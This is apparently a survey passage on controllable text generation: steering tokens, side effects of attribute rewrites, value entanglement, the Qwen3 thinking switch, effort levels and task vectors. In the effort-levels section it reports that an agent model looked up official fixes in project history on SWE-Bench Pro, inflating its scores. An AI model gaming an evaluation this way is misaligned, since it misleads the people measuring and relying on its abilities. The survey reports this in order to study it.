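The combined prompts joined the two learned prompts with a word such as "then". T5 could evidently perform both edits but often couldn't combine them. Training on other pairs of edits helped even when those pairs shared neither edit with the tested pair, raising the average to 70.61. T5 therefore seems to have learned something general about combining edits, much as the translation models did with language tags.

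Training on pairs of edits barely helped T5 summarise English documents in French, although it had learned summarising and translation separately. Its score for overlap with the reference summaries rose only from 22.32 to 22.43, while doing the two tasks in separate steps scored 33.68. Even among the edits, one pair reached only 12 per cent after training on all the others. Current chat models routinely summarise English documents in French, so these results are mainly of historical interest, but later researchers have returned to the idea of learning how to combine tasks.

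### Steering tokens and a learned "and"

Radevski, Gashteovski and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Steering of Large Language Models with Steering Tokens*, tried to learn how to combine settings separately from learning the settings themselves. They chose 15 behaviours that a program can check, covering the answer's language (Spanish, French, Italian, Portuguese or German), length in words, number of sentences, and case (lower, upper or title).

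Each behaviour gets a steering token, a new entry in the model's vocabulary that comes after the user's question. The model's own parameters stay fixed, and training changes only the vector that represents the new token. The method is self-distillation, in which a model learns from its own behaviour under different conditions. One copy of the model receives the question x with a written instruction, such as "Answer in French", and the other receives x with the token instead. Training reduces

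L = KL( p(y | x, instruction) ‖ p(y | x, token) ),

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart two probability distributions are and is zero when they are identical. The researchers used ten wordings of each instruction so that the token would not depend on any one of them.

They then froze the behaviour tokens and trained one more token, "and", which goes between two others. The first copy now received two written instructions, and the second received the first behaviour token, "and", and the second behaviour token. To stop "and" from becoming a copy of some behaviour, they added an orthogonality term to the loss,

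L_orth = Σ_b cos²(e_and, e_b),

where e_and and e_b are the vectors for "and" and for behaviour b. The cosine is zero when two vectors are at right angles, so the term is lowest when "and" points in a direction unrelated to every behaviour.

Four behaviours had their own tokens but never appeared in the training of "and": German, title case, a length of 70 to 90 words, and a length of three sentences. An "unseen" combination in the table below contains at least one of them. The figures are the percentage of Qwen3-8B's answers that satisfied every setting, averaged over all orders of the settings.

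| Method | Two settings, seen | Two, unseen | Three, seen | Three, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written instructions | 90.7 | 71.8 | 83.7 | 54.0 |
| Steering tokens with "and" | 90.9 | 76.9 | 83.1 | 59.5 |
| Both together | 92.2 | 76.3 | 87.9 | 62.9 |
| Steering tokens side by side, without "and" | 81.3 | 62.1 | 59.6 | 33.2 |
| Merged LoRA adapters | 81.5 | 44.8 | 58.4 | 17.6 |

The unseen combinations are harder than the seen ones, which makes the drop in score between them easy to misread. Written instructions don't use the "and" token, so no combination was unseen for them in this sense, yet their score also fell, from 90.7 to 71.8. German spelling, for instance, uses capitals to mark nouns, which conflicts with title case. It is fairer to compare methods on the same combinations, where the tokens had an advantage of about 5 points on the unseen ones and none on the seen ones.

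With written instructions, Qwen3-8B followed a single seen setting 94.8 per cent of the time and one of the four held-out settings 81.6 per cent of the time. If it followed each setting independently, it would follow two seen settings together 90 per cent of the time and three 85 per cent, which is very close to the actual scores. This independence baseline predicts 73 per cent for three settings with one held out, and 54 per cent for three held-out settings. The actual average over all three-setting combinations with at least one held out was 54.0 per cent, so some of them must do much worse than the baseline predicts. The same is true with steering tokens, so the "and" token improves on written instructions but doesn't remove the conflicts.

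To merge adapters, the researchers trained one LoRA adapter per behaviour, randomly dropped some of the changes in each, scaled up the rest to compensate, and averaged the results into a single adapter. The adapters were not trained to work together, whereas "and" was trained on pairs. Steering tokens placed side by side are a fairer comparison because they were not trained together either. They scored about the same as the merged adapters on seen combinations but much better on unseen ones, with 33.2 against 17.6 per cent for three settings. Averaging separate changes to the same weights seems a particularly poor way to combine demanding settings.

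It is less clear how much the orthogonality term helps. On the smaller Qwen3-4B, it raised the score on unseen pairs from 55.2 to 70.8 when "and" started from the vector for the ordinary English word. When "and" started from a vector of zeros, the researchers' usual choice, the score was 67.6 without the term and 65.0, 69.1 and 63.9 with it at weights of 0.25, 0.5 and 1. Only 0.5, the weight they used, improved the score.

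Steering tokens are also more sensitive to order than written instructions when there are three settings. Radevski and colleagues averaged the gap between the best and worst order of each combination. For Qwen3-8B, they report an average gap of 25.5 points for tokens and 18.1 for written instructions in their main results, but 21.2 and 15.1 in later tables. They don't explain the discrepancy, but the gap is larger for tokens in both sets of figures.

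Tokens don't outperform written instructions on every model. On unseen combinations of three settings, the 8-billion-parameter Llama model scored 39.5 per cent with tokens and 40.2 with instructions. Using both raised the score to 52.9 and also beat instructions alone on the other models tested. None of the models had more than 14 billion parameters, so it is unknown whether much larger ones would benefit.

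The researchers also tested the largest model, Qwen3-14B, with a fourth setting that called for an answer in JSON. The model satisfied all four settings 53.5 per cent of the time with tokens alone, 64.4 per cent with written instructions, and 67.5 per cent with both. The average gap between the best and worst order of the tokens reached 60 points, so anyone using tokens alone would have to test the order of every combination.

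## Side effects: changing one attribute and moving others

A model can satisfy every explicit request in a prompt and still change something the user wanted to keep. Suppose someone asks for a harder version of a story and gets one that also reads like a legal notice. A test that only checks whether the text became harder would count this as a success. To test selectivity, researchers also have to measure the attributes the user did not ask to change.

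### Three measures of a rewrite

Chang, Schnabel and colleagues (2025), in *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation*, do this by treating each text as a point in a space with one axis per attribute, scaled from 0 to 1. Let z₀ be the source text, z* the user's goal and ẑ the model's output. On any axis that the user didn't mention, z* has the same value as z₀. If e = z* − ẑ is the remaining gap, and u is a vector of length 1 pointing from z₀ towards z*, then

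steering error = ‖e‖,

miscalibration = |e · u| / ‖z* − z₀‖,

orthogonality = ‖e − (e · u)u‖ / ‖ẑ − z₀‖.

For example, suppose the first axis is reading difficulty and the second is formality. A user has a text at (0.3, 0.4) and wants it harder to read but no more formal, so the goal is (0.6, 0.4). The model's rewrite is at (0.5, 0.7). On Chang and colleagues' scale, the user wanted to raise the text from a US school grade of 5.8 to 8.9. The rewrite reached 7.9 and was much more formal than the original.

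- The steering error is the distance from the output to the goal. The gap is (0.1, −0.3), so the distance is √(0.01 + 0.09) = 0.32.
- Miscalibration is the error along the requested direction, as a share of the requested change. The rewrite fell 0.1 short of a change of 0.3, which gives 0.33.
- Orthogonality is the share of the model's movement that was at right angles to the request. The text moved 0.36 in total, and 0.3 of that was in formality, which gives 0.83. (The two parts add up as squares, so the other part is 0.55, not 0.17.)

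Orthogonality is the sine of the angle between the change the user requested and the change the model made. Despite the name, a high value is bad. The angle here is about 56 degrees.

A model can get a low orthogonality by doing very little. If it returns the text unchanged, its miscalibration is 1, but Chang and colleagues treat this as having no side effects. Orthogonality also reflects more than side effects when a user requests several changes. If the user wants difficulty and formality both raised by 0.3 and the model raises only difficulty, the orthogonality is 0.71, even though no unrequested attribute changed.

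### The text-rewriting experiments

Chang and colleagues measured four attributes with fixed formulas, so that they wouldn't mistake a judge's errors for the model's:

- Reading difficulty is the Flesch–Kincaid grade, 0.39 × (words per sentence) + 11.8 × (syllables per word) − 15.59.
- Formality rises with the share of nouns, adjectives, prepositions and articles, and falls with the share of pronouns, verbs, adverbs and interjections.
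- Vocabulary diversity depends on how far a text runs, on average, before repeated words become common.
- Length is based on the number of words.

The study used 64 texts from news articles, Reddit posts, novels and television recaps, with 32 goals for each. Every goal changed three of the four attributes by 0.1 to 0.7. The prompt added "slightly" to small changes and "much" to large ones, and instructed the model not to change anything else, even if the result sounded unnatural. The goals covered the space of possible changes evenly, so an unusual request such as "more formal but shorter" counted as much as a common one.

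The median steering error of Llama-3.3-70B was 0.452, whereas choosing a random level for every attribute would give 0.770. If a user wants a change of 0.4 in each of three attributes, leaving the text alone gives an error of 0.69. So the model moved texts towards their goals, but a typical rewrite was still far from its goal.

Its median orthogonality was 0.718, the lowest of any model with a single attempt. A rewrite with this score has moved slightly farther off the requested direction than along it. Larger models were better calibrated but improved little on orthogonality. Median miscalibration fell from 0.667 for Llama-3.1-8B to 0.455 for the 70-billion-parameter version.

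Some miscalibration is inevitable because "slightly" has no exact meaning. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) note in *From Words to Widgets for Controllable LLM Generation* that users rely on vague modifiers such as "more concise" and then have to correct the result. They turn such phrases into sliders and other controls, which helped their 12 study participants reach a target more precisely.

Since every goal involved three attributes, the figure of 0.718 mixes real side effects with requests that the model only partly carried out. Requests that mentioned difficulty but not formality give clearer evidence. On these requests, when Llama-3.3-70B made texts harder to read, it tended to make them more formal too. It also did worse when asked to move the two attributes in opposite directions, with a median steering error of 0.535, compared with 0.404 when asked to move them in the same direction.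 GPT-4.1 and the largest DeepSeek and Qwen3 models in the study showed the same pattern.

### Better prompts, repeated attempts and training

Chang and colleagues tried several remedies on Llama-3.1-8B. Changing the prompt mainly improved calibration. When they suggested specific edits and dropped the instruction to leave everything else alone, median miscalibration fell from 0.667 to 0.444. Orthogonality stayed high with every prompt they tried.

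Best-of-N sampling, in which the model writes N versions and software keeps the one with the lowest steering error, worked better. With four attempts, Llama-3.1-8B reached a median error of 0.404, better than GPT-4.1's 0.429 with one attempt, and its orthogonality fell to 0.673. The model can therefore produce more selective rewrites but rarely does. Further gains took many more attempts, since each doubling of N, up to 128, lowered the median error by at most 0.031. The method also needs a way to score each version, which is easy for word count but much harder for an attribute like warmth.

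The researchers then used reinforcement learning, in which the model generates rewrites and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. They used an easier test that covered only difficulty and formality, and each request changed one of the two. The table gives means on texts not used in training.

| Llama-3.1-8B | Steering error | Miscalibration | Orthogonality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.300 | 0.986 | 0.147 |
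| Before training, best of 128 | 0.210 | 0.683 | 0.121 |
| Trained to reduce miscalibration only | 0.210 | 0.542 | 0.366 |
| Trained to reduce orthogonality only | 0.386 | 1.463 | 0.025 |
| Trained to reduce steering error | 0.119 | 0.294 | 0.160 |

Training on the full steering error reduced that error by 60 per cent, but nearly all of the improvement was in calibration, and orthogonality rose slightly. (Chang and colleagues write that it fell to 0.121, but in their table that figure is for best-of-128.) The comparison is a little unfair to the trained model, because the untrained one avoided side effects partly by returning 13.2 per cent of the texts unchanged. The trained model never did this and made much larger edits, but about the same share of its movement was off target as in the untrained model.

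Training for only one of the two components made the other worse. The model trained only on orthogonality had an average miscalibration above 1, so the attribute the user wanted to change typically ended up farther from the goal than it started.

Chang and colleagues also report that training made control of the two attributes more independent. They tested requests to change both at once, which the model had not trained on. Mean orthogonality, where lower is better, rose from 0.216 to 0.322 for requests in the same direction and fell from 0.330 to 0.317 for requests in opposite directions. The gap closed mainly because performance on the easier, same-direction requests got worse, so this is weak evidence that the model learned to separate the attributes.

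In one of their examples, the trained model was asked to make a news story much more informal and added fillers such as "like" and "totally". These lengthened the average sentence from 23 to 33 words, which raised the difficulty score by 3.9 grades. Slightly shorter words lowered it by 1.2, leaving a net increase of 2.7 grades. Few readers would find the chatty version that much harder, so part of this side effect probably comes from the scoring formula.

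*A Closed-Loop Control Architecture for Reliable Constraint Satisfaction in LLM Text Generation* (2026) acknowledges a similar problem. Its software repeatedly adjusts a text until a readability formula gives the target score, and the same formula is used to measure success. A high success rate shows that the software can control the score, but not that people find the text as easy or hard to read as intended.

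### Are some attributes linked in language itself?

Chang and colleagues argue that it is reasonable to expect a model to change a text's difficulty and formality separately, even though harder texts are often more formal. Their formulas measure difficulty by sentence length and syllables, and formality by parts of speech, so a writer can in principle adjust one without the other.

They also checked whether the models had added links between attributes. They fitted a statistical model to Llama-3.1-8B's rewrites to account for the source text and the instruction, then examined the changes it left unexplained. Several attributes were positively correlated across the source texts, but many of these correlations reversed in the unexplained changes. This suggests that the language model wasn't simply preserving patterns in the source texts, although this was a small check on one model.

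The reply shows that the attributes can be separated, but not that this is easy. English nouns tend to have more syllables than pronouns, so replacing "she" with a noun raises both scores. In one example, the user wanted an informal story made more formal but easier to read. The untrained model raised the average word length from 1.1 to 1.7 syllables, which added about 7 grades. The trained model raised it only to 1.4 and cut the average sentence from 22.5 to 12.5 words, just enough to offset the longer words. A user who wanted only the tone changed might not want the sentences shortened this much.

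A comparison with human editors would help most here, because it would show how much of the 0.718 a competent writer could avoid, but Chang and colleagues don't report one. Even if a link in the language explains a side effect, the side effect remains, so a teacher who needs a formal text for nine-year-olds still has to check the reading level.

### Side effects in newer models

The models in these experiments date from 2025 or earlier. *Voice Under Revision* (van Nuenen, 2026) tested the more recent GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, though their developers have since released newer models. Each model rewrote 300 personal stories under three prompts. One prompt asked it to improve the story while preserving its meaning, another asked it only to rewrite the story, and the third asked it to improve the story while preserving the author's voice and emotional tone.

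All three models shifted each of the 13 measured features of style in the same direction. Their versions had fewer contractions and first-person pronouns, longer words and a more varied vocabulary. The average shift ranged from 0.60 to 1.45 standard deviations, depending on the model. The meaning stayed much closer to the original than the style did, as measured by a separate model that compares texts.

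Not all of this is a side effect, because someone who asks for an improved story may want less repetition. The prompt about the author's voice is the better test. It reduced the shifts by 32 per cent but didn't change their direction. It was better at stopping the models from adding dramatic phrases than at getting them to keep contractions and first-person pronouns. Van Nuenen also cites Abdulhai and colleagues (2026), who found that even requests to correct only the grammar can make a text more formal and less personal. So newer models still have substantial side effects when they rewrite text, although we can't infer from these results how they would score on Chang and colleagues' measures.

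### Value entanglement

When a prompt tells a model which attribute to judge, the judgement may depend on a different one. In *Value Entanglement*, Cho, Li and Leshinskaya (2026) tested whether models confuse moral, grammatical and economic value. They wrote 17 sentences describing actions from very good to very bad, and made four versions of each with an increasing number of grammatical errors. In a second set of 68 sentences, they added a background object, such as a watch, at four price levels.

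People's ratings of morality and grammar were almost uncorrelated (0.05), but Qwen2.5 7B's had a correlation close to 0.5. On a grammar scale from −10 to 10, the model gave −3.77 to a grammatically correct sentence about abandoning one's children at a rest stop, while people gave it 8.22. The model gave 9.29 to a sentence about paying for clean water in poor villages, which contains a small mistake as printed, while people gave it 4.95.

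More models had the same problem when rating price, including some small commercial ones. GPT-5.4 nano's price ratings correlated with morality at 0.46. But the effect was close to zero for GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, for both grammar and price.

To test whether models might be reacting to how pleasant a sentence is, Cho and colleagues repeated the test with morally neutral sentences that ranged from pleasant to unpleasant. For grammar, the correlation with pleasantness was weaker than the correlation with morality in all 11 affected models, and significant in only one. For price, the correlation with pleasantness was significant in 8 of 19, so pleasantness may explain part of that effect.

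The effect was asymmetric, since grammar and price had little influence on moral ratings. To test whether moral information caused the errors, the researchers subtracted a model's average activations for bad actions from those for good ones, which gave a "moral" direction. They then reversed the part of each activation that lay along this direction. At the best layer, the correlation between Qwen2.5 7B's price ratings and real prices rose from 0.20 to 0.55, and grammar ratings also improved. Ratings of unrelated attributes, such as the size of animals, did not change. This is good evidence that moral information was interfering, although removing the direction instead of reversing it had no reliable effect.

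Similar asymmetries appear in activation steering, which shifts a model's activations along a chosen direction to change its behaviour. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) measured how 67 behaviours affected one another in three open models, and found that strengthening behaviour A could increase B while strengthening B reduced A. *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs* (2026) reports that related traits such as warmth and sycophancy have similar directions, and proposes adjusting the directions to be at right angles. This adjustment may not remove every side effect, because the angle between two directions is the same whichever behaviour is steered, and so can't alone explain an asymmetric effect.

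Cho and colleagues also tried three changes to the prompt on the models that had shown the effect. The table gives the number of models in which the correlation with morality was still statistically significant.

| Addition to the prompt | Grammar (of 11 models) | Price (of 19 models) |
|---|---|---|
| A definition of the attribute | 6 | 5 |
| Examples with ratings | 10 | 16 |
| An instruction to reason step by step | 0 | 4 |

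Definitions helped, particularly with price. The definition of economic value included an instruction to ignore moral and emotional connotations, while the definition of grammaticality only included one to ignore plausibility of meaning, which may explain the difference. The table somewhat overstates the benefit because it omits correlations that aren't significant, which with 68 sentences means those below about 0.24. Mistral Small 4, for example, dropped out of the grammar column when its correlation fell from 0.29 to 0.18. Examples with ratings made the confusion over grammar worse in 10 of the 11 models.

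Step-by-step reasoning was much more effective. It brought every grammar correlation down to between 0.06 and 0.16, close to the human figure. But it did not always work for price. Gemma 2 27B's correlation rose from 0.56 to 0.69 when the model reasoned first.

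## The thinking switch in hybrid reasoning models

Step-by-step reasoning brought the models' grammar ratings close to people's in the tests of value entanglement, but it also makes answers slower and more expensive. A hybrid reasoning model can therefore either write out long reasoning before it answers (thinking mode) or answer directly (no-think mode). The switch between these modes is about the simplest control signal possible, since it has two values and doesn't involve the topic, language or format of the reply.

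### How Qwen3 switches modes

A Qwen3 reply begins with a reasoning block, enclosed between two markers, followed by the answer. When the prompt includes the "/no_think" flag, the model writes an empty block, as it learned to do in training. The chat template can instead insert the empty block before the model starts writing.

The template therefore guarantees an empty thinking block, but the model can still reason in its answer, because the same parameters produce the answer whether thinking is on or off.

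According to the *Qwen3 Technical Report*, the Qwen team trained Qwen3 on some thinking examples without a flag so that it would think by default. They also put several "/think" and "/no_think" flags in longer training conversations and taught the model to follow the last one.

The Qwen3 team trained its largest models to reason before training them to switch thinking on and off. It fine-tuned them on long worked solutions, then used reinforcement learning on 3,995 problems with checkable answers. In the next stage, called thinking mode fusion, it fine-tuned them further on a mixture of thinking and no-think examples. The thinking examples were the model's own solutions to problems from the first stage, which covered mathematics, code, logic and science. The no-think examples covered mathematics, code, translation, creative writing and role-play. The flag was therefore informative for mathematics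 problems, which could appear in either mode, but probably redundant for role-play. In a final stage of reinforcement learning, obeying the flags was one of many behaviours the team rewarded.

The models with 14 billion parameters or fewer learned the switch by distillation instead. They were first trained on a larger model's outputs in both modes. They then generated their own answers in either mode, and training adjusted their token probabilities to match the larger model's. Researchers mostly test these smaller models, and those results don't directly test the fusion stage.

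### How much reasoning is left in no-think mode

Wang, Yang and colleagues (*Demystifying Hybrid Thinking*, 2025) tested Qwen3-8B on MATH500 (500 competition problems), AIME24 (30 harder problems from an American contest) and the GPQA science questions. They counted tokens, and also words such as "wait", "hmm" and "alternatively", which are typical of a model reconsidering its work. The last row of the table divides their totals by ten attempts per question, the number the accuracy figures imply.

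| Qwen3-8B | MATH500, think | MATH500, no-think | AIME24, think | AIME24, no-think | GPQA, think | GPQA, no-think |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (%) | 92.8 | 82.9 | 63.3 | 24.0 | 59.1 | 47.9 |
| Average tokens | 4,384 | 958 | 11,395 | 4,062 | 7,451 | 1,365 |
| "Wait" and similar words per answer | 16.7 | 0.1 | 40.6 | 0.6 | 33.4 | 0.3 |

The switch has a large effect, but it doesn't remove all reasoning. On one AIME24 problem, the model left the thinking block empty and then wrote "Wait" in the answer itself as it reconsidered. This is leakage, meaning behaviour that belongs to one setting but appears under another. In a revised version of the paper, another language model classified 92 to 100 per cent of the no-think outputs as containing reasoning.

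The judge's figure looks far worse than the word counts, probably because they measure different things. Even a direct solution to a competition problem usually contains several steps of working, which a judge can reasonably call reasoning. Nearly every answer leaks if any inference counts as leakage, but if the term covers only the hesitation and backtracking of thinking mode, Qwen3-8B leaks about one such word for every eight answers on MATH500.

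Wang and colleagues also compared Qwen3-8B with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an earlier model without a thinking mode. The earlier model averaged 703 tokens on MATH500 and 1,729 on AIME24, and never used the counted words. This is weak evidence that the thinking mode causes the extra length, because the models differ in many other ways. For instance, Qwen3's pre-training included a stage with more mathematics, code and reasoning text. The baseline is also uncertain, because the paper reports its MATH500 accuracy as 60 per cent in one table and about 75 per cent in others.

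They therefore ran a better comparison, training several models from the same starting point on 80,000 examples each from the same collection of mathematics problems. They trained one model only on direct answers, one only on long reasoning, and the hybrid on a mixture. The table gives the no-think results on MATH500.

| Starting model | Training examples | Accuracy (%) | Average tokens | "Wait" and similar words per answer |
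|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | direct answers only | 53.1 | 430 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | both modes | 77.4 | 2,971 | 12.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | direct answers only | 21.0 | 510 | 0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | both modes | 42.8 | 770 | 0.2 |

The starting model and the source of the problems were the same, so pre-training can't explain these differences and the mixture must be responsible. However, the mixture had five thinking examples for every four direct ones, so the hybrid models were trained on only about 36,000 direct answers instead of 80,000. Some of the extra length may come from having fewer direct answers to train on.

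Accuracy rose by about the same amount in both hybrids, but their answers changed very differently. Qwen's no-think answers became almost seven times as long and full of self-corrections. Llama's accuracy doubled with only 260 more tokens and hardly any self-correction. So the thinking examples seem to have made Llama better at mathematics in general, in addition to whatever reasoning leaked into its answers.

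The AIME24 results are harder to interpret because the paper contradicts itself. In the revised comparison, the Qwen hybrid averages 854 tokens in no-think mode with 5 per cent accuracy, which would be only slight leakage next to the 583 tokens of the version trained on direct answers. But the same two numbers appear elsewhere for a different model, which Wang and colleagues trained with more data and an improved method. The first version of the paper, and an appendix of the revised one, give the hybrid 5,744 tokens and 23.3 per cent. These figures fit the MATH500 results much better, so the leakage on AIME24 was probably large. (The appendix labels this model as trained in two phases, so it isn't certain exactly how Wang and colleagues trained it.)

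Mixing the modes can also affect the thinking mode. Qwen's thinking accuracy on MATH500 barely changed, but Llama's fell from 85.5 to 72.2 per cent, and its accuracy on AIME24 fell from 40.7 to 10.0 per cent. Again the hybrid had seen fewer examples, and Llama's thinking accuracy depended heavily on the amount of data in other experiments, so it's unclear how much of Llama's drop comes from interference between the modes.

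### Four changes to the training

To find out what reduces leakage, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on different mixtures of mathematics examples. They identified four factors that shorten no-think answers. The results below are for MATH500 in no-think mode.

| Change | Training examples | Average tokens | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| More data | 20,000 → 140,000 | 2,214 → 776 | 60.1 → 63.9 |
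| Different questions for each mode | 40,000 | 1,438 → 943 | 62.1 → 61.8 |
| Twice as many no-think as thinking examples, instead of roughly equal numbers | 80,000 | 1,086 → 761 | 63.2 → 66.8 |
| Thinking examples first, then both modes | 80,000 | 1,086 → 640 | 63.2 → 51.9 |
| Thinking examples first, then both modes | 140,000 | 776 → 586 | 63.9 → 63.6 |

More data had the largest effect and didn't lower accuracy. On mathematics, the only subject in the training data, no-think answers after training on 140,000 examples were not much longer than the original model's average of 609 tokens. On GPQA, the same increase in data shortened no-think answers only from 5,503 to 4,583 tokens, compared with the original model's average of 977. The model had apparently learned to answer mathematics problems directly, but not science questions. Llama's answer lengths on GPQA were erratic, falling to 987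 tokens with 80,000 examples and then rising to 3,353 with 140,000.

The result on different questions probably doesn't contradict the translation experiments, where a tag became more reliable once the same input had appeared with different tags. All the questions came from one collection of mathematics problems, so a model presumably couldn't infer the mode from the question even when no question appeared twice. Without pairs, the same number of examples also covers about twice as many different questions, which may explain the shorter answers. The benefit wasn't general. For Llama, the two arrangements differed by less than 50 tokens on MATH500 at every size tested, and for Qwen the unpaired version was 6 to 7 percentage points less accurate with 20,000 and 80,000 examples.

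A larger share of no-think examples lowers accuracy in thinking mode. When the ratio of thinking to no-think examples went from 2:1 to 1:4, Qwen's thinking-mode accuracy on AIME24 fell from 31.3 to 20.6 per cent, and Llama's fell from 19.3 to 5.3 per cent.

Two-phase training resembles the order the Qwen team used for its largest models. It made no-think answers shorter at every size, but with 20,000 to 80,000 examples it lowered no-think accuracy by 11 to 19 percentage points. With 140,000 examples, the loss disappeared for Qwen, but Llama's accuracy was still 7 points lower and its answers were only about 50 tokens shorter.

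Wang and colleagues recommend two-phase training on 140,000 examples. They kept the paired questions because using each question only once would have limited the dataset's size. Compared with ordinary mixed training on 80,000 examples, their method shortened no-think answers on MATH500 from 1,086 to 586 tokens with about the same accuracy. Over the whole test, occurrences of "wait" and similar words fell from 5,917 to 522. Of the 500-token reduction, about 310 came from the additional data and 190 from the two phases.

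Wang and colleagues suggest that thinking examples interfere with what the model learns about answering directly, and that these changes reduce the interference. This would be entanglement through shared parameters, which is plausible, and Sadrieh and Štefánik found that different prompt templates call for conflicting changes to the same parameters. But Wang and colleagues did not test their explanation, and a larger dataset might help just because it gives the model more practice with the switch. Giving each mode some weights of its own would test the explanation more directly, and later work has done this.

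### Effort levels

Qwen3 also has a thinking budget, which is related to the effort levels of newer models but sets a strict upper limit on the reasoning, which effort levels usually don't. When the reasoning reaches a length the user has chosen, software stops it and inserts a sentence saying that time is limited and the model has to answer now. The Qwen team did not train the model to answer from unfinished reasoning, and reports that the ability emerged from learning both modes.

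The same word can also refer to quite different training. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (Sun, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) summarises what developers have disclosed. OpenAI trained gpt-oss to follow a keyword in the system message. DeepSeek trained separate specialist models with different length penalties and distilled them into DeepSeek-V4. Moonshot penalised Kimi K3 for exceeding a token budget set for each problem, and Thinking Machines Lab gave its model Inkling a numerical effort value along with a per-token penalty. These methods all affect how much a model writes, but none ensures that a higher level will solve every problem that a lower level solves.

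More effort helps on average. *Medmarks* (Warner, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026) tested two gpt-oss models at low, medium and high effort on a large set of medical tests, and scores rose with effort on nearly all of them. The exceptions were PubMedQA, which asks questions about research abstracts, and MedHALT-NOTA, where the right choice is "none of the above". The benefit seems to be greatest on hard questions. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (Arthur, 2026) used 160 short puzzles about which of two events best explains a story, and found that more effort raised accuracy on the hardest third. *An Empirical Study of Reasoning Steps in Thinking Code LLMs* (Xue, Uddin and Wang, 2025) found that cutting 10 to 30 per cent of the reasoning steps often did no harm on standard programming tasks but significantly lowered success on hard ones.

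A user can expect a higher effort level to use more tokens over many requests, but can't reliably predict the length of any one answer, because length also depends on the question. The gpt-oss models spent more tokens on questions that they got wrong, which Warner and colleagues attribute to the difficulty of the questions and not to harm from extra thinking. With effort left at its default, Arthur found that gpt-oss-120b wrote more about puzzles that took people longer to solve (a correlation of 0.55 after controlling for puzzle length). Answer lengths at neighbouring effort levels therefore probably overlap considerably, and a hard question at low effort may well get more reasoning than an easy one at high effort.

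### When more effort doesn't help

Sun and colleagues tested eight recent models at every effort level each model offers. Two of the four tests used single questions. In the other two, the model worked as an agent, running commands or editing software over many steps.

The models evidently don't stop early just because a task is easy. When a model solved a task at every effort level, extra effort could not improve the result, but it still raised the cost. On Terminal-Bench, a set of 89 command-line tasks, moving from low to extra-high effort made these tasks 2.5 times as expensive for GPT-5.6-sol and 3.0 times as expensive for Claude Sonnet 5. On the programming test SWE-Bench Pro, GPT-5.6-sol's average cost rose from $0.27 to $1.24. In the most extreme case, the highest level cost 42 times as much as the lowest.

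Models also failed some tasks at a higher effort level that they had solved at a lower one. When GPT-5.6-sol went from high to extra-high effort on Terminal-Bench, it solved five new tasks but failed eight it had solved before, so its total fell from 76 to 73. Sun and colleagues ran each agent task only once per level, and a further test with four runs per task produced such reversals about as often as chance would. The losses therefore don't show that extra effort makes particular tasks harder, but users can't count on a model to solve a task at a higher level just because it did so at a lower one.

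Turning reasoning off can raise the cost. On agent tasks that GPT-5.6-luna solved at every reasoning level, it averaged 21.5 model calls with reasoning set to "none" and 5.4 at low effort. Each call has to process the whole history so far, so "none" cost 4.6 times as much as low effort.

Effort also changed how the agents worked. The original version of SWE-Bench Pro contained each project's history, including the official fix for the problem. GPT-5.6-sol read the fix in 15.9 per cent of tasks at low effort and 75.0 per cent at extra-high effort. After the researchers removed the history and restricted internet access, its success rate at extra-high effort fell from 77.3 to 59.1 per cent, so part of the apparent benefit of effort came from looking up answers. Xue and colleagues, however, found that o3-mini, an older model, kept the same logical structure at different effort levels. But their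 tasks called for a single piece of code, which gave the model much less room to change strategy than an agent has.

Choosing a level in advance is also difficult for models. When Sun and colleagues let models pick their own effort from the task description, the models did no better overall than a random choice. A better method was to start at the lowest level and retry at the highest only if an external check rejected the result. For every model and test, this matched or beat always using the highest level, often at lower cost. On Terminal-Bench, for example, GPT-5.6-sol's success rate rose from 83.0 to 88.6 per cent while its cost fell by 17.4 per cent. The comparison somewhat favours this method because it allows a second attempt after a failure. The method also needs a reliable way to check answers, which is easy for code with tests but much harder for medical advice.

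### Is leaked reasoning a failure?

Leakage of reasoning into no-think mode can help users who mainly want correct answers. The Qwen hybrid got 77 per cent of MATH500 right in no-think mode, while the version trained only on direct answers got 53 per cent. The recommended recipe removes some of this extra reasoning, which improves control but leaves most people with a science question worse off. On MMLU-STEM, a set of science and mathematics questions, it cut no-think answers from 2,014 to 957 tokens, but accuracy fell from 81 to 61 per cent.

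Short answers don't have to be this much less accurate, though. Before any of this fine-tuning, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct answered 75 per cent of MATH500 correctly in about 609 tokens. After the full recipe, its no-think mode used almost the same number of tokens but answered 64 per cent correctly. Some of the accuracy that leaked reasoning seems to add may therefore only make up for accuracy the model lost by training on this particular set of direct answers.

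Longer answers can also bring no benefit. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, the original model answered 69 per cent of questions correctly in an average of 17 tokens. With the recipe, the no-think mode used 736 tokens and got 56.5 per cent right. It rarely used words like "wait", so it may have been writing in the style of a worked mathematics solution rather than reconsidering its answer.

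Whether leakage counts as a failure of control depends on what the user thought the setting meant, as with Anthropic's effort levels. Qwen3-8B's no-think answers were about four times as long on AIME24 as on MATH500. That would be sensible for a setting called "brief", since harder problems need more working. But it would be a problem for a developer who chose no-think because an app has to reply within a second, and who would need a token limit as well as the switch.

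## How the model represents the selected task

A model's outputs can show that a thinking switch leaks, but not how the network represents the mode. Researchers who look for such representations in a model's activations have mostly studied very short tasks, such as naming a country's capital. Many of their prompts contain examples instead of an instruction, as in "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Corn →". The model has to infer the task from the examples, which researchers call in-context learning. Here the examples act as the control signal, and "Corn" is the material.

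### Task vectors

Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, proposed that a model handles a prompt containing examples of a task in two stages. The earlier layers compress the examples into a single vector, and the later layers use that vector to process the new input. They tested this with activation patching, which replaces activations in one run of a model with those from another.

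1. Give the model the examples followed by a dummy word, "Plum →", and save the activation at the last arrow after layer L. Because of the dummy word, the saved vector can't depend on "Corn".
2. Run the model again on "Corn →" alone, without examples.
3. At layer L of this second run, replace the activation at the arrow with the saved vector, and let the remaining layers finish.

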